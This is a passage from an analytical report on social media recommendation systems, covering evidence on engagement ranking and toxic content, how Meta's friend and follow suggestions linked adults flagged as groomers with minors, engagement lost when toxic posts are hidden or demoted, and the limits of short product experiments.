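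A milder complaint about engagement ranking is that it favours shallow videos. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, using 13 recommenders and a week of data on 10,000 users of a short-video service. A language model, checked against human raters, scored about 150,000 videos from 0 (mainly provokes a feeling) to 6 (builds a general model or principle). The researchers then compared the recommended videos with a random selection.

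On the full dataset, the 13 recommenders were roughly 80 to 130 times better than chance at finding videos that users had interacted with. The average depth of their recommendations, converted to a 100-point scale, was between 6.7 and 7.6. Random selection scored 6.6 because the pool of videos was itself shallow. All 13 recommended slightly deeper videos than random selection did, so the results don't support the paper's claim that they preferred shallow videos.

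This doesn't rule out engagement ranking as a cause, because the pool consisted of videos that people had watched on a working service. The service's recommender had influenced which videos they watched, and creators may have made the videos with that recommender in mind. Shallow videos also aren't necessarily harmful, and the lowest scorers included dance and comedy clips.

### Why the answers differ

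Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared the ranking with different alternatives. A chronological feed still depends on which accounts the user follows, and the ranking may have influenced those choices. TipTop's random feed removes the individual user's taste but still reflects the average user's, and if the videos in its pool are shallow, the feed will be too. None of these alternatives is neutral, so each experiment measures only the effect of moving from one particular system to another.

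The ranking's influence on what people see also varies by platform. On TipTop, where follows hardly matter, the recommender selects nearly everything. On Facebook or X, people have a network of accounts they are connected to, and much of what they see stays the same when the algorithm changes.

The studies also differ in what they count as harmful. Milli and colleagues asked readers to judge hostility, Kalra used a machine's toxicity score, and Li and colleagues looked for physical, sexual and hateful content. In the YouTube experiment, recommendations involving physical harm became less common over the 30 rounds, while sexual and hateful ones became more common on the homepage, so a single total for harmful content can hide opposite trends.

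Whether hostile posts change people's attitudes is also a separate question from whether people see them. The Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change in attitudes from swapping the whole feed. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports that moving only the hostile political posts on X changed people's feelings about the other party. Swapping the whole feed alters many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Most of these tests were also short. Kalra's random feed ran for almost eleven months, but her figures for views and shares come from the first month. None of the tests gave creators a reason to change what they post.

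Average effects can hide harm that is concentrated in a few users. Kalra's 27% combines a group whose toxic views halved with one whose toxic views rose by almost a third. If a ranking tripled exposure for one user in a hundred and left everyone else's unchanged, average exposure would rise by only 2%, which is too small for most of these experiments to detect. None of the experiments specifically recruited vulnerable people, such as teenagers with an eating disorder, so a small average effect is weak evidence about how ranking affects them.

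### How much weight each cause carries

Ranking seems to moderately increase the average user's exposure to harmful content. On Twitter, it made the political tweets users saw about a fifth more likely to be hostile. On TipTop, it raised views of toxic posts by just over a third compared with the random feed. In both cases, most of the harmful posts would have appeared without the ranking. People wrote them, and other people followed, watched or forwarded them.

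The ranking matters much more for users with a strong taste for such posts. It doubled their exposure on TipTop, but could do so only because they had shown that taste. Without it, they barely replaced the extra posts by searching. Their exposure therefore depended on both the ranking and their own taste.

Ranking may also be easier to change than users' taste. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022 to build a simulation that modelled what users saw separately from how they reacted. A simulated chronological feed spread people's attention over more accounts and made audiences less segregated. Warning users about misinformation in advance, or prompting them to think about accuracy, left segregation almost unchanged.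 The comparison slightly favours changing the feed, because those warnings and prompts have only small effects on behaviour to begin with. But they are among the tools platforms have for influencing users, and a company can change the order of a feed overnight.

The largest uncertainty is how much ranking creates the tastes it later serves. The accounts that people began following on X suggest that it creates them to some extent. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to different rankings from their first day, before recommendations had shaped their habits. Kalra's experiment excluded everyone who joined after it began, so it did not test this.

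## How do friend and follow suggestions connect people with those likely to harm them?

A suggested person can have a more lasting effect than a hateful post. A user can scroll past the post, but someone who becomes a friend or follower can keep seeing what the user posts and can often send messages. Suggestions can also put the person being suggested at risk. When Instagram suggests a 13-year-old's account to an adult, the child has no way of knowing.

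### How the list fills with children

Platforms choose whom to suggest mainly through shared contacts, as Facebook's People You May Know does, and through similar behaviour. If people who follow one account tend to follow another, the system suggests the second to anyone who follows the first. Instagram calls its suggestion feature "Accounts You May Follow".

Suppose a man opens an Instagram account and follows ten young gymnasts. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the system then takes these steps:

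1. It looks for accounts similar to those ten. Most of them belong to other young gymnasts.
2. It estimates from his history that he has a 20% chance of following each one, compared with 2% for a local restaurant, so the gymnasts go to the top of his list.
3. He follows four of them, and the system records four successes.
4. His history now contains fourteen gymnasts, so the next search finds more of them and the estimates rise.

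The system can make these suggestions without data on anyone's age or the man's intentions. A coach, an aunt or another gymnast could have the same history. Dropping age from the model's inputs would change little, because the pattern of follows carries much of the same information.

In internal tests in June 2019, Meta's staff found that users who followed minors' accounts got suggestions of similar accounts, and photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In another 2019 test, Instagram put a minor among the top suggestions for an account that behaved like a groomer, an adult who befriends children to abuse them. Staff wrote that the algorithms had "worked as intended", according to documents submitted to a US Senate subcommittee by Norring (2026),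 in *Testimony*. Norring is a campaigner whose son died from fentanyl poisoning after, she says, Snapchat connected him with a drug dealer. The system had suggested an account that the user was likely to follow, so there was no bug to fix.

Facebook friend requests have to be accepted, which can make the problem worse because Meta predicts whether the suggested person will accept. One input it lists for this prediction is the share of past requests that person has accepted. Suppose the system scores each suggestion by multiplying the chance that the user sends a request by the chance that the suggested person accepts it. (Meta's description doesn't give the formula.) If a man likely to harm children has a 20% chance of sending a request to each of two girls, and one accepts 90% of requests and the other 10%, their scores are 0.18 and 0.02, so the more trusting girl ranks far higher. If she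 accepts, he has a mutual friend with each of her friends, and each classmate who accepts adds another mutual friend with the rest.

Facebook's final filter can catch an offender's profile if the company has already identified it, but it has no reason to catch a child's profile suggested to an offender, because the child's profile breaks no rule. The harm comes from pairing the two people, so checking only the suggested profile will miss it. Users can restrict friend requests to friends of friends, which also limits who sees them in People You May Know, but this offers a child little protection against an adult who has already befriended a classmate.

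### What Meta counted

The most detailed figures come from an internal report on inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram, which executives shared in June 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented it in court six years later, during an antitrust case against Meta. Minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram suggested to groomers, the company's term for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children, compared with 7% of those it suggested to all adults. Over three months, Instagram suggested about 2 million minors' accounts to groomers, and 22% of those suggestions led to a follow request, according to the excerpts that Norring submitted.

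Her submission multiplies the last two figures to conclude that roughly 440,000 children received such requests, but that doesn't necessarily follow. If the 2 million counts suggestions, some children probably received several requests, which would put the number below 440,000. If it counts children, and Instagram suggested many of them more than once, the number could be higher.

The ratio of 3.9 also doesn't isolate the recommender's effect, because it partly reflects whom these adults had already chosen to follow. It also depends on how Meta identified groomers. If Meta labelled accounts as groomers partly because they followed many children, their suggestions were almost certain to include a high share of minors. If it labelled many harmless adults by mistake, the gap for real groomers was probably wider than reported. Either way, more than one in five of these suggestions led the adult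 to try to follow a child, which counts as a success by the system's own measure.

A later audit instead examined the adults Instagram suggested to teenagers. US school districts suing Meta describe its findings in a court brief, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). On a single day in 2022, the Accounts You May Follow feature recommended to teenagers 1.4 million accounts that had potentially engaged in inappropriate interactions with children.

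The 2022 figure isn't comparable with the two million accounts in three months, although it is more than sixty times the latter's daily average of about 22,000. The two figures count different people, and "potential" violators may be a much broader category than groomers. An internal analysis in 2019 had already estimated that 3.5 million profiles were interacting inappropriately with children through Instagram's direct messages.

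### Conflicting dates and percentages

The evidence for dating the figure of 2 million minors to 2019 is stronger than for 2023. Bloomberg Law reported the number from the June 2019 document shown in court, and Norring's excerpts date the same wording to that year. The school districts date the figure to 2023, and After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an essay about their brief, repeats that date. The districts may have been citing a later document that repeated the figure.

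The date matters because Meta says it began work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. A figure from 2019 shows only that the problem was still large after the first year or so of that work, whereas one from 2023 would suggest that five years of it had largely failed.

The sources also differ slightly on the share of minors among those suggested to groomers. The New Mexico court quotes a June 2019 document that gives 26%, not 27%. That document counts "people" who were "Teens", while the 27% is a share of follow recommendations, so the two figures may be different counts. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

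Facebook's figures are less well documented. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections", according to the same court. Another employee put its share of inappropriate adult–minor contact at 75%, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Engadget and excerpted in beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram's algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*. Neither account explains how the employee reached the figure.

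Even if the percentages are right, turning off People You May Know might not prevent 75% or 80% of the contact, since some adults would find children through search or groups instead. There is also no figure for harmless friendships. If the feature produced 80% of those too, it would be how most people connect on Facebook, and no more likely than other routes to create dangerous connections. But for a company deciding whether to suggest children to strangers, the total number of harmful connections matters more than whether the feature produces a disproportionate share of them.

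Some employees thought the decision was obvious, and one asked why the company had "not just turned off PYMK [People You May Know] between adults and children". The Journal reported that executives rejected a recommendation to redesign the algorithm so that it would stop suggesting adults to minors.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended a similar choice in a deposition played at the New Mexico trial, calling it "proportional risk mitigation" (Lee, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri’s words used against them in never-before-seen videos*). Instagram tried to identify adults who seemed risky and removed them from its follow suggestions, but still suggested connections between teenagers and other adults.

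### The New Mexico findings and Meta's reply

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. After a jury trial and a second phase without a jury, the judge found in August 2026 that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to those children, when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. The judge cited Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, who testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", even when the interest is little girls.

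The judge also found that recommended connections between adults and adolescents create "the most significant harm" in grooming, sextortion (usually threatening to publish a victim's sexual images) and other forms of exploitation. WhatsApp, another Meta product, lets people exchange encrypted messages but doesn't recommend people or content. The judge found that it did not contribute to the problem, which supports the finding about recommended connections.

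The judge based this finding on the evidence at one trial and didn't estimate how many children would have escaped harm without the suggestions. The judge also found that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, so Meta's suggestions can explain only some of this sextortion.

Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, told the jury about another internal document. It showed that about 8 million accounts were known to have interacted inappropriately with children, and that minors made up about 31% of those accounts' friends. According to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, Levine said the accounts had found these minors through the recommendation algorithm. The percentage alone can't show how the accounts found them, because it counts all friendships, however they began.

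Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* that Meta called the evidence in the FTC case "out-of-context and years-old" and said New Mexico's complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Meta's opponents did choose which documents to present, and percentages from 2019 are a poor guide to Instagram today. But the documents' age doesn't undermine their explanation of how the suggestions arose. Meta could provide current figures by repeating the 2019 count and publishing the result.

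Meta's account of when it acted is harder to assess, because a company can start work on a restriction years before applying it consistently. Work that began in 2018 is compatible with bad figures in 2019, but the school districts quote a document indicating that Facebook was still recommending minors to "potentially suspicious adults" through at least the end of 2023. Levine also described an email from that year in which Kevin Martin, a senior policy executive at Meta, listed the company's limits on contact between adults and minors and said they had never been enforced.

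### What protects teenagers now

In 2021, Meta introduced technology to identify adults who had shown suspicious activity, such as being blocked by a teenager. Meta says it doesn't suggest these adults to teenagers or teenagers to them, and that it stops the adults from finding or following teenagers' accounts. In September 2024, after years of internal argument over lost growth, Instagram launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default. Only people connected to a teenager can send them messages, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to change these settings.

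The New Mexico judge credited Meta with "significant improvements" during the case but ordered it to stop recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults in the state.

The rule on messages blocks strangers, but a stranger becomes a connection once the teenager follows them. Following a single suggested account could therefore undo the protection. When Béjar and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Teen Accounts between March and July 2025, Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, who could then message them, according to After Babel.

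### Restricting by age instead of by risk

A system that looks for risky adults needs evidence, such as blocks or reports, and much of that evidence comes from children the adults have already approached. A new account has no such record. An age rule avoids this problem by never suggesting a minor to an adult who isn't already connected to them. A man who follows ten child gymnasts gets no suggestions for others, and neither does a coach or an aunt. The company needs only the two users' ages and doesn't have to decide who is a predator.

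Suppose that 100 of 100,000 adults are groomers, and that a risk filter catches 70 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The other 30 groomers still receive suggestions of children, and the filter restricts 999 harmless adults. An age rule against suggesting minors to any adult stops these suggestions to all 100 groomers. It affects the other 99,900 adults only slightly, because minors made up 7% of the accounts Instagram suggested to adults, according to Meta's 2019 figures, and the next adults on the list could replace them. The rule also doesn't imply that anyone is dangerous.

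Some of the lost suggestions would have been welcome. In 2020, Meta said it was holding back some protections because it didn't want to stop parents and older relatives from contacting younger family members on Facebook. An internal document called this reason "less than compelling" and said the company had sacrificed children's safety for a "big growth bet", according to the complaint described by Ortutay.

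Without suggestions between adults and minors, relatives, teachers and coaches would lose only a prompt, since they usually know a child's name and can search for it. The New Mexico order still allows such searches. The loss is greater for people who wouldn't think to search, such as distant cousins in different countries. A strict rule would also stop an 18-year-old from seeing suggestions of 17-year-old schoolmates, though an exception for small age gaps could solve that. Meta's figures described here don't include how many adult–minor suggestions led to such friendships, so it is unclear how much legitimate users would lose.

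Applying the same rule to stop suggesting adults to teenagers would block more suggestions that users want, because the musicians and athletes teenagers want to follow are mostly adults. A company could exempt well-known public accounts and block the rest. That would still address much of what the 2022 audit measured if most of the suspicious accounts belonged to private individuals.

An age rule depends on the company having accurate information about users' ages. A 2018 internal report, which Levine read to the jury, said that Instagram had struggled to police inappropriate interactions partly because it didn't collect users' ages. The New Mexico judge called age verification "the key" to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, because adults can pose as teenagers and children can claim to be older. The rule also can't prevent harm by other minors, or stop an adult from finding a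 child without a suggestion. But estimating someone's age is usually easier than working out their intentions, and the company can do it before anyone has been hurt.

### Suggested groups

Group suggestions can also introduce a user to thousands of people at once. *Facebook Likes Extreme Content* summarises a 2020 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that a 2016 internal Facebook presentation attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to the company's own recommendation tools. As with the 80% figure for People You May Know, it would help to know how many people joined harmless groups in the same way. The figure does show that most of these members had not found the groups just by searching for extremists.

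People You May Know draws on shared group membership, so a person who accepts one group suggestion may then see friend suggestions for the group's members. Those members' own friends and groups can lead to further connections.

In August 2020, Facebook's data scientists warned executives that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the platform's top "civic" groups, which deal with politics and related issues. One group of 58,000 members contained "enthusiastic calls for violence every day", according to another Journal article, reproduced in a hearing record of the US House of Representatives (2023). Another group claimed to be run by fans of Donald Trump, but "financially motivated Albanians" ran it.

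In January 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would stop recommending civic and political groups. Like an age rule, the change removed a whole category of suggestions without requiring anyone to judge each case. It also prevented harmless local campaign groups from gaining members through Facebook's recommendations.

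## How much engagement is lost when harmful content is removed?

When a recommender stops showing a post, it shows another one instead. A company that removes harmful posts therefore keeps some of the engagement they brought in. But it may also lose engagement with other posts if people start to use the product differently.

### Direct losses and changes in behaviour

Suppose a filter removes 4% of the posts people view, and each of those posts earned 1.5 times the average engagement. Together they brought in 6% of the total. If the posts that move up earn the average amount, they return 4%, and the net loss is 2%. In general:

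direct loss = share of views removed × (engagement per removed post − engagement per replacement)

Both engagement figures are multiples of the average. Replacements come from further down the ranking, so they may get slightly less engagement than average. If they get 0.8 times the average, the loss is 2.8%. If nothing replaces the removed items, the loss is the full 6%.

A company can estimate this direct loss from its existing records. Any further loss comes from changed behaviour, such as shorter visits, fewer replies or a move to a rival, which the company needs an experiment to measure. If the direct loss is 2% and visits also become 3% shorter, engagement falls by about 5%, more than half of it from changed behaviour. Behaviour can also change in the company's favour if the removed posts had been driving people away.

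### Six weeks with toxic posts hidden

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how removing harmful content affects engagement. In the summer of 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded participants' activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random.

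Software scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, the level at which about three in ten human raters would call a text toxic. Content from further down usually moved up to fill the gap. The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity score of what people saw fell by 73%. The platforms received no signal that anything was missing and kept offering as much toxic content as before. The extension didn't work on phones, where participants spent about two fifths of their Facebook and Twitter time.

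The table gives the change in each daily measure, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors:

| Daily measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% (−15 to −4) | −1% (−10 to +7) | −7% (−13 to −1) |
| Visits | −12% (−28 to +4) | −24% (−41 to −8) | −22% (−40 to −3) |
| Posts and comments offered | −23% (−30 to −16) | 0% (−8 to +9) | −5% (−14 to +4) |
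| Advertisements offered | −27% (−36 to −17) | −6% (−12 to +1) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% (−34 to −15) | −13% (−20 to −7) | not measured |
| Likes, posts and shares | −10% (−21 to +1) | +4% (−5 to +14) | +36% (−1 to +72) |

The figures for posts and comments offered help separate the two kinds of loss because they include hidden items as if the user had seen them. Hiding items can't by itself lower these figures. On Facebook they still fell by 23%, which means people scrolled through less.

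The fall in Facebook time also looks too large to be a direct loss. The extension hid only 4.9% of Facebook content. If people spent as long on each replacement as on the average post, they would have had to spend almost three times as long on each hidden post to account for a 9% fall. Changed behaviour probably explains much of the fall, although the interval for time includes a fall of only 4%.

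Ad views on Facebook fell by about as much as post views, because Facebook places ads between posts in the feed. An estimate based on time spent would therefore have badly understated the lost revenue. At the 2022 US price of $6.72 per thousand views, showing 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents per user per day.

On Twitter, people visited less often, but their total time on the platform did not clearly change, so their visits seem to have become longer. They opened fewer comment sections but did not like or post noticeably less. The researchers attribute this difference to likes being public endorsements, while clicks on an argument are private. Across the three platforms, engagement fell more among people whose feeds had been more toxic than the median before the experiment.

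Participants may have spent much of the lost time on rival sites. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day (0.2 to 3.4) on 38 other social and messaging sites where the extension hid nothing, and nearly all of the increase was on social media such as Reddit. The estimated losses on the three treated platforms add up to 2.3 minutes a day, but both figures are too uncertain to reliably estimate the share of lost time that moved elsewhere. Participants don't seem to have switched to their phones, since they also posted less from Twitter's mobile app.

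Participants' own writing also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter (10% to 41%), with no clear change on YouTube. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call this contagion, but part of the drop may simply be because people can't write angry replies to posts they haven't seen.

### How firm the loss is

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because the method used to calculate them works best with many days of data. The researchers also tried grouping each person's days together, a common approach that is more cautious here. With that approach, the fall of 0.054 standard deviations in their overall engagement index was significant only at the 10% level, though the fall on Facebook alone was still significant at the 5% level. A narrower index that they had registered before the experiment fell by 0.032 standard deviations.

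The experiment was also too small to measure the losses that product teams care about. Its standard errors imply that it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall in time only if the fall was about 8% or more on Facebook, or 12% or more on Twitter. The lack of a clear effect on Twitter time is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only unusually large estimates can be distinguished from noise, so the true loss on Facebook may well be below 9%. Detecting a 0.5% loss on Facebook as reliably would take about 250 times as many people.

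A more serious problem is that no group had an equal number of harmless posts hidden at random, since any interference with a ranking tuned for engagement might reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier experiment on Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources without reducing time spent. They also found that hiding toxic posts barely changed the mix of topics people saw. Both findings make this explanation less likely, but a group with random posts hidden would have settled the question.

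Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues have revised the paper since these figures appeared in January 2025. In the May 2026 abstract, they still report that hiding toxic content reduced time spent, content consumption and ad views, made users' own posts less toxic and led people to use other platforms more. They removed an earlier statement that engagement and welfare are "not necessarily aligned".

### Curiosity and welfare

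That statement rested on a second experiment, with 4,120 American adults recruited online. The researchers invited them to bid for a job transcribing 100 social media posts and gave them two posts for practice. For the second practice post, one group got a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, and another got the same sentence about Mondays. A third group got an obscene insult, and a fourth got a polite version of it.

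Each post had a link to its comments. People earned nothing for opening it and doing so took time, but 34% opened it for the second post. People shown a toxic version of a post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click the link (3 to 9 points). The effect was 9.4 points for the hateful post and a statistically insignificant 2.8 points for the obscene one. No recommender was involved, so this supports the idea that toxicity itself attracts engagement.

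The bids served as a measure of welfare. If people clicked because they enjoyed such posts, they should have accepted less money to read more of them. Instead, participants asked for $0.62 more after the hateful post, on an average of about $13.60, and almost the same as the control group after the obscene one. The $0.62 difference stops being significant when the analysis leaves out the pilot study or anyone who failed a comprehension question. The ratings fit the bids, though. People found the hateful post less entertaining than its harmless version (24 against 35 out of 100) and the obscene one slightly more entertaining than its harmless version (39 against 34).

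So a company can lose clicks without its users losing anything they valued. But hiding toxic posts may make people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic content for six weeks from randomly chosen users in a new sample of 664 desktop users. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people felt lonelier and thought less highly of their own morals relative to other people's.

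This result is surprising and needs to be replicated. The 2022 experiment found no effect on well-being, but only 384 people answered its final survey. If removing harmful content does harm users, some of the lost engagement had some value to them, perhaps because it gave them company or reassured them that they behave better than others.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Platforms can demote harmful content instead of hiding it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. In one of two parallel experiments, with 727 people, a browser extension pushed any post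 with at least four of these signs far down the feed for a week, after three days of ordinary use.

Such posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. In the other experiment, adding hostile posts cooled feelings by a similar amount.

The researchers changed their account of the effect on engagement between versions of the paper. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports no significant effect and says that any effect would probably be small. But people with the cleaner feed reposted 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. The experiment couldn't distinguish this fall of more than a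 third in reposting from chance, so it can't rule out a serious loss of engagement.

The *Science* version found a loss of engagement. When harmful posts were demoted, participants spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports slightly less time and slightly fewer likes. The preprint's "no significant effect" therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that demotion doesn't reduce engagement.

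The preprint also reports that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, replacing a hostile political post with a moderate one would cause no direct loss of engagement, while replacing it with a holiday photo would cause some.

### Promoting better posts

The largest independent test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives on all three sites. The alternatives mostly aimed to reduce hostility between political camps by promoting or inserting posts such as compassionate comments or news from reliable outlets. Only one was also designed to push toxic posts down.

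Averaged over the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, where the experiment could detect a change of about a third of a minute a day. Participants in the 2022 experiment spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in their browsers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes would have been less than 3% for them. On average, the five alternatives also narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100.

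The gain in time spent on X goes against the usual assumption that a company's own ranking already maximises use. If X's ranking fell short of that maximum, a change could both reduce hostility and increase time spent. But more time doesn't necessarily mean more revenue, and one alternative reduced time on X. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

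Participants also reported slightly worse experiences of social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. This result came mainly from two alternatives, one that added news and one that showed political posts that contradicted party stereotypes. The version that demoted toxic posts had no significant effect on reported experience, and it and the version that added news were the only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being from the five alternatives together, which is some evidence against the worrying mental health result, although most of the alternatives weren't designed to remove toxicity.

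It makes sense that the loss was smaller here than in the hiding experiment, because people received content chosen to be good in place of what was removed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes another feed experiment, in which more diverse posts reduced toxic exposure and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, people can enjoy a platform as much while using it less. Kalra's random feed, which dropped all personalisation, is at the other extreme, with a 35% fall in time spent.

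These experiments suggest that removing toxic or hostile posts is more likely to reduce engagement slightly than not at all, at least on Facebook. They don't support a single percentage, because the estimates range from a loss of about a tenth of time spent on Facebook to a small gain on X, and the experiments differed in their rankings, years and definitions of harm.

### If every platform made the change

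A platform that removes harmful posts on its own risks losing users to rivals that still show them. Suppose it loses 5% of its users' time: 2 points directly, 1 point because people close the app sooner, and 2 points because they go to a rival for the missing posts. If the rival removes those posts too, the loss falls to 3%. Even if people switch only to fill spare time, each platform gains some users from the others when they all remove the posts, which offsets part of its loss.

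The 2022 experiment falls between these two cases. The extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so a participant who left Facebook for Twitter saw a filtered feed there too. Facebook might have lost more engagement if it alone had made the change, and less if Reddit and the other 37 sites had also made it.

When a user spends a minute on Reddit instead of Facebook, Facebook loses engagement but the industry doesn't. One of the experimenters argues in ProMarket that platforms may moderate too little because each counts its own loss and ignores its rivals' gain. A rule that applied to all platforms would remove some of the disadvantage of moderating. It would work less well if users moved to platforms it didn't cover, and *Toxic Content and Engagement* (Rizzi and Stalinski, 2025) warns that regulation does push users towards less regulated spaces. The regulated platforms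 would lose those users' engagement, and the users might see more toxic posts than before.

The loss also depends on how many people get the change. In all these experiments, only a few people had altered feeds, and almost everyone they followed had the normal one. Changing everyone's feed might lead people to write fewer toxic posts, which would reduce the direct loss because there would be less to remove. But if people also wrote fewer replies, their friends would have fewer reasons to come back, and the loss would grow. Creators might start writing for the new ranking. The company could also choose better replacements than a browser extension can, because it can pick from every available post.

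Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed. To make up for 27% fewer views, Facebook would need to raise its price per view by more than a third. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers care that much. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers worried about what their ads would appear next to. The average price of a thousand views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

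## When do short experiments give the wrong answer?

Removing a harmful pattern may reduce engagement in the first few weeks and raise it later, or the loss may keep growing. Few product tests last long enough to find out. Typical experiments run from three days to three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Social media companies can finish a test in under a week because their users come back so often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has testified that very short experiments were common at Meta.

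Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. In a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The workshop's participants named some exceptions, including changes to how a system rates the quality or relevance of content. Removing a harmful pattern is often a change of this kind. Microsoft once deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, which could look like engagement in a short test, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

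The evidence that reversals are rare also has a gap. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies tend to stop tests early when the results look clearly bad. If engagement falls in the first two weeks after a removal and the company ends the test, nobody learns whether the loss would have reversed.

### A break-even example

Suppose a company removes a harmful pattern and sessions per user fall by 1%. The removal also makes the product a little less unpleasant, so the share of users who leave each month falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. For a fixed group of users, the ratio of sessions under the new version to sessions under the old one after t months is:

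0.99 × (0.982 / 0.980)^t

| Months after the change | Sessions compared with the old version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.9% |
| 2 | −0.6% |
| 5 | just above 0 |
| 12 | +1.5% |
| 24 | +4.0% |

The new version overtakes the old one after about five months, but it takes roughly ten months in total to make up the sessions lost early on. A two-week test and a two-month test would both show only a loss, so the short test would count as correct in a comparison like Netflix's.

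After two weeks, about 1.0% of the old version's users have left, compared with 0.9% of the new version's. With about 150,000 users in each group, a company could detect that difference if it knew who had left. But on day 14 it can't tell whether someone who last opened the app on day 9 has left permanently.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the removal cuts sessions by 5% instead of 1%, breaking even takes just over two years. If the lower rate of leaving lasts only three months, the new version stays 0.4% behind permanently.

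Real effects on retention also build up over time. According to the workshop, when a change in ranking affects the number of daily users, it takes about a month for half of the effect to appear. If the effect builds up smoothly, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

Short experiments can also make a harmful change look good. Simionato (2026), in a paper on estimating long-term effects from short tests, describes changes that look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but reduce total value by driving users away.

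Companies try to avoid waiting for long experiments by predicting long-run effects from short-run figures. These predictions work best for changes similar to those the company has already tested in long experiments. In one workshop participant's example of how they can fail, people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but it would have no reason to expect more activity on day 60.

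### What users learn slowly

Google ran some of the best-documented long tests of how advertising changes users' attention. A company that shows more ads gets more clicks at first, but users may learn to ignore the ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how Google separated this learning from the immediate effect in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015).

Google showed one group of users a changed set of search ads for about three months, while another group saw the normal set. It then treated both groups identically, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had experienced earlier.

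This method produces no result until the three months are over, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it showed the changed set of advertisements to a new random group of users who normally saw the usual ones, and compared them with users who had been seeing the changed set for weeks. Both groups saw the changed set that day, so the difference between them showed how much the long-exposed users had learned. Those users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

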